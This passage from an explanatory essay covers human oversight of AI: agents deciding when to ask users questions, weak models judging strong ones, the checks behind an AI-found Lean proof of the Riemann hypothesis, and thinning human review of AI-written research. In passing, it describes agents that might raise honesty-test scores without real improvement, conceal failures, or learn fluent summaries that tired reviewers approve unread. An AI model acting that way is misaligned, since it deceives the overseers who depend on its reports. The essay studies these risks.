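(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%.

The answer would give the system some information, but not enough to change its decision to use ordinary milk, so the question isn't worth asking even if it takes no time or effort. A system of this kind would not ask the doctors about the Parkinson's injection if it treated their answers as guesses. But REVOIR chooses between asking and acting, so it would then act on its own best guess. That is safe only if the available actions include waiting or doing nothing and the system gives enough weight to the harm it might do.

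In a simulated household with cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a system that always asked. Ordinary models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers.

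When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. That makes sense for a task like making an omelette, but it wouldn't work for an irreversible plan or for a mistake the user can't recognise. The simulated users were language models with settled preferences. In the part of the study on ambiguous questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

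Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, studied goals that users leave out because they misunderstand the system. For example, a bank customer tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account and causes an overdraft. In the experiment, models were given some of a user's goals in a planning puzzle, along with the plan the user expected, and had to name all the goals. None asked a question first, though the instructions told them to give an answer.

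The researchers then had the models ask questions, with another model, Deepseek, answering as the user. In puzzles about stacking blocks, the model Gemma found exactly the right goals in 47% of cases, up from 11%. In puzzles about planetary rovers, the model Qwen's rate fell from 52% to 37%. Gemma's average over five kinds of puzzle rose from 18% to 24% with one wording of the instructions and from 12% to 27% with another. Qwen's average fell from 29% to 24% with the first wording and barely changed with the second.

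One reason for the losses is that after the answers, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. Deepseek, which had a complete list of the user's goals, also made mistakes. It sometimes replied that there were no goals beyond those on the list, although the questioner hadn't seen the list. So a query can fail even when the judge knows exactly what they want, if they misunderstand what information the system lacks.

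### What a model judge shares with the system it judges

A weak language model has usually learned from much the same kind of human writing as a strong one. It may be bad at recognising a sarcastic review, but it probably has some concept of sarcasm, and the strong model has a better version of it. So these experiments mostly widen the gap in skill, while both models keep roughly the same concepts. A person who has to judge a technology based on unknown physics may entirely lack the concept they need, like the 11th-century reader with the sketch of an air conditioner. If so, success rates for model judges will overestimate how well people would do.

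Burns and colleagues give two more reasons to expect this. The first is that a strong model has read many examples of people doing the test tasks well, so a weak judge only has to draw out what the model has already learned. Those examples would not include knowledge that no person has. The AlexNet test partly avoids this problem because the stronger vision model had never seen labels for its photographs, but the labels still named categories that people had invented. The second reason is that today's strong models are bad at imitating weaker models' mistakes, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting people's mistakes. Those systems could more easily learn to say what a person would believe, as the human simulator does in the vault.

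The substitution can also make people look worse than they are. Users often know things about what they want that a weak model doesn't. People may also make different mistakes from the models they judge, which could let them catch an error that two similar models share. The debates about unfamiliar science are consistent with this, since they helped people more than they helped any of the models.

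Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether weak models can stand in for human judges by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and comparing the results. Children that age lack many adult concepts, and the adults running the experiment would still know the right answers.

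## AI results accepted without being understood

In an experiment, somebody knows the right answer and can grade the judge's work. In 2026, people began to accept important AI results that nobody fully understood or could grade. Mathematicians did this with a famous proof, and AI companies are doing it with a growing share of their own research.

### Two lines and 17 million

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No readable paper came with it. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians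 Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that it had only 60,000. Alpöge himself had not mastered much of the mathematics.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Nobody could have read the proof in a day. They relied instead on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to judge Lean code, especially when AI has written it:

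1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed, but not that they typed what they meant. In Buzzard's example, someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and all *n* ≥ 3". The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, since an AI system could prove it and seem to have proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

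The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines of Lean, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation, they mean:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

An expert can compare each condition in the statement with a textbook. The statement excludes the negative even numbers, which were already known to be zeros of the zeta function. It also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must return something for every input. Specialists in Lean and number theory vetted this definition for Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The full proof, exported in a form that other programs can check, takes up 61.6 gigabytes.

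People could answer the other three questions with computers. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. To check that it proved the right statement, the communities wrote a separate file containing only that statement and Mathlib's definitions, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in the file. This guards against a proof that redefines a term such as "zeta function" somewhere in its 175,187 files.

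That summer, a bug in Lean let a false proof through. Leonardo de Moura, who created the language, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step, and a week-old version of an independent kernel called nanoda, which had a different bug.

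The Riemann proof therefore went through several kernels, two of which come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of these two kernels and its proof under heavy human supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked that proof. So part of the evidence people now use to check AI proofs came from an AI system. But nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, also accepted the Riemann proof.

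Before these checks, a file presented as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have proved what mathematicians meant by it, or something else under the same name. People found out which it was without following the argument. So people can sometimes answer a question about the goal even when they can't understand the method.

This worked under unusually good conditions. Mathematicians had already made the goal precise, a machine could check the result, and a proof has no side effects. Ensuring that last condition took some care. When Buzzard examined an earlier AI proof, he isolated the code on his computer because it could in theory have deleted his files. The communities checked the Riemann proof in an exported form that cannot run. The Parkinson's injection meets none of these conditions. Nobody has a two-line definition of recovery, no program can confirm that a patient meets it, and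 the injection may have side effects.

### Statements that are hard to check

Even within mathematics, some statements are too long for an expert to check at a glance. On Xena, Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines define the terms in the theorem's statement. These terms include the sporadic groups, which fit none of the general families, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

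Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, though it is better evidence against some mistakes than others. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition left a group off, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a loose definition let extra groups in, the theorem would still be true and could still be proved, though it would be weaker than the one mathematicians wanted.

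Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, with Lean code for 290 of their theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

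Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a mismatch of this sort in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent experts from translating one short statement correctly. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's release had no such mismatch because it had no written proof to compare with the code.

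### What mathematicians want from a proof

The checks didn't satisfy everybody. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas. People also didn't have to take the theorem on trust, since they could in principle check the proof themselves. On this view, mathematicians who accept an unread proof get the answer but give up the understanding that made proofs valuable.

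People have always had to take some mathematics on trust, and a readable proof can be less reliable than one that nobody has read. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on each other outside their own fields and that their proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. One expert had been reading it for months, but according to Torres, people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

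The concern about losing ideas is harder to answer. Whether the loss matters depends on what a proof is for, and mathematicians disagree about that. Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

This disagreement is a case of an ambiguous goal. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" could mean "establish that it is true" or "find an argument that people can understand". Before computers, a proof that mathematicians accepted normally did both, so the examples could not separate the two readings, just as the photographs could not separate tanks from sunny days. A proof that exists only in Lean is a divergence case, because it satisfies the first reading but not the second. Buzzard's questions settle which theorem Alpöge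 proved, but not which kind of proof people wanted. De Toffoli and Duede would probably answer that second question differently from Hales, although all three understand it.

### Making the proof shorter

If people want to understand the proof, someone will have to rewrite it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Stan Letovsky suggests that the main requirement for an understandable proof may be that it is short when written using a library of shared concepts. If the library already defines a group or a modular form, a proof can use the term without defining it. A proof also gets shorter when its author notices a repeated pattern and defines it once.

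The Riemann proof fits this account fairly well. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers mapped the code and found that only 6.6% of it went into the final argument itself. The rest built tools for the argument, including mature theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting unused code would have saved only about 8%. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude published a complete rewrite. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves exactly the same statements and passed all the checks.

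The rewrite of the proof has two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The readable edition is about four times as long, which suggests that a shorter proof isn't always easier to read. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria other than size.

People have begun to understand the new proof. Within a day of its release, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, had divided the argument into 14 components and summarised it under three headings. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 others but does not fully prove any of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October experts managed to unpack an AI proof of a weaker result about the same zeros. So the obstacles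 to understanding the new proof may turn out to be mostly time and unfamiliar theory, which people can overcome.

### Research that people approve unread

AI companies have no kernel to check whether a piece of research did what they meant. Bodkin and colleagues collected reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and from Anthropic that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. This means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person doesn't have to understand the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

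Research on assisted evaluation mostly prepares for AI work that is too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of work will probably overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. To test whether review is already weakening, they studied public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code. They compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months to June 2026. They analysed 42 accounts separately because these submitted very many changes, apparently with automated tools.

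| Measure | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by another person, ordinary accounts with no sign of AI | about 80% | about 80% |
| Changes reviewed by another person, high-volume accounts | about 50% | under 30% |
| Comments per line, no sign of AI (early 2024 = 100) | 100 | 46 |
| Comments per line, signs of AI (early 2024 = 100) | 100 | 36 |

Ordinary reviewers still opened the same share of changes, but their comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier rate. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as before. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.3, so that person's code may have received slightly more comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average over all changes, but it supports the claim that volume is the problem.

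The evidence that AI authorship itself reduces review is weaker. Comments also fell on code with no sign of AI, although some of that code probably came from AI tools that left no trace. Changes with signs of AI were reviewed less often, typically by 8 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. The drop for high-volume accounts also shrank to about 40% among projects that were active throughout. All these projects are public, so the figures don't show how carefully people review code inside the companies.

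Reduced review matters for disambiguation because a high-level request can be interpreted in many ways. A researcher might ask an agent to make a model more honest. Like the doctors who see only the patients' test results, a researcher who reads only the agent's summary and the model's scores on honesty tests can't tell whether the agent made the model more honest or only raised its scores.

Bodkin and colleagues say that approval without understanding is meaningless. The Riemann proof is a counterexample, since the communities had excellent reasons to approve an argument they did not understand. The claim is more convincing for a training method or an experiment, because no short statement captures the goal and no machine can confirm that the work meets it.

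### How supervising can weaken supervisors

More reviewers might help with volume, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising them. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the task itself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar effect in automated industry an irony of automation. As a system handles more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need for the rare occasions when it fails.

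Training could make this worse. If a company trains an agent on people's approvals, a tired person who accepts any fluent explanation rewards the agent for fluent explanations. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and people will examine its work even less. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval made people worse at spotting its errors. The effect here would go further, because the people judging the work would also be losing their skill.

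Mitchell and colleagues present this as a position, not an experiment, and support it with earlier research on automation, studies of writers and programmers, and people's own accounts of working with agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and they may if companies give them time.

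Some of the proposed remedies would be easy to test. People could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which might make them less likely to accept a model's wrong answers, as Shi and colleagues observed people doing. A company could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch. This would measure the reviewers' current error rate, but only for kinds of error that somebody already understands.

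### Examining the researchers

Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure understanding directly through *comprehension audits*. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and study it. They then interview the people responsible, at short notice, for about 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must show a thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the code and the process, but good familiarity with the results is enough. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its right to release anything.

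The auditors wouldn't have to examine everything. If a share *f* of the company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one, but 90 audits are needed for the same chance if only 5% would fail. The audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous project, unless the auditors have some idea where to look.

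An audit of this kind would locate part of the comprehension limit. A company that knew which projects its staff couldn't explain would know which of their approvals to distrust, and a learner that relies on human answers needs the same information. But the audits deliberately don't require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do this well. A team could therefore pass by explaining every line of its training code, without knowing what goal the training had given the model.

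No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about three months and 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, but only 150 hours from the company's staff.

### The two cases side by side

The five obstacles to judgment affect the proof and the companies' research differently:

| Obstacle | Riemann proof | AI research in companies |
|---|---|---|
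| Too much to examine | 17 million lines, but a two-line statement | Probably the main obstacle so far |
| Knowledge that somebody could teach | Very broad, and experts are now learning it | People could learn the code, but have less time and practice |
| Missing concepts | Perhaps in the method, but not in the statement | Likely where people try to explain a model's inner workings |
| Hidden facts | Very few, since the kernels check every step | What a model has learned, and whether an agent concealed a failure |
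| Unsettled wishes | Whether a proof has to be understandable | What counts as good behaviour in a new situation |

The first three obstacles affect the proof's method much more than its goal. In the companies, they make it hard to tell whether a result serves the goal at all, and there is no equivalent of the two-line statement.

Neither case shows how often people accept something they would reject if they understood it. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so dozens of experts stopped their other work to check the proof. When Buzzard wrote about OpenAI's October papers, nobody had yet tested many of them in the same way. Success with the Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people will treat an ordinary result.

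The figures on code review compare different periods, and much besides AI changed between them. Reviewers may have commented less because they were overwhelmed, because the code had improved, or because automated tools had already caught the obvious mistakes. To separate these explanations, a company could randomly assign some AI-led changes to a reviewer who reads all the code and others to one who sees only a summary. It could plant the same flaws in both groups and count how many got through. The difference would show how many more flaws reviewers catch by reading all the code, at least for the kinds of flaws that someone understood well enough to plant.
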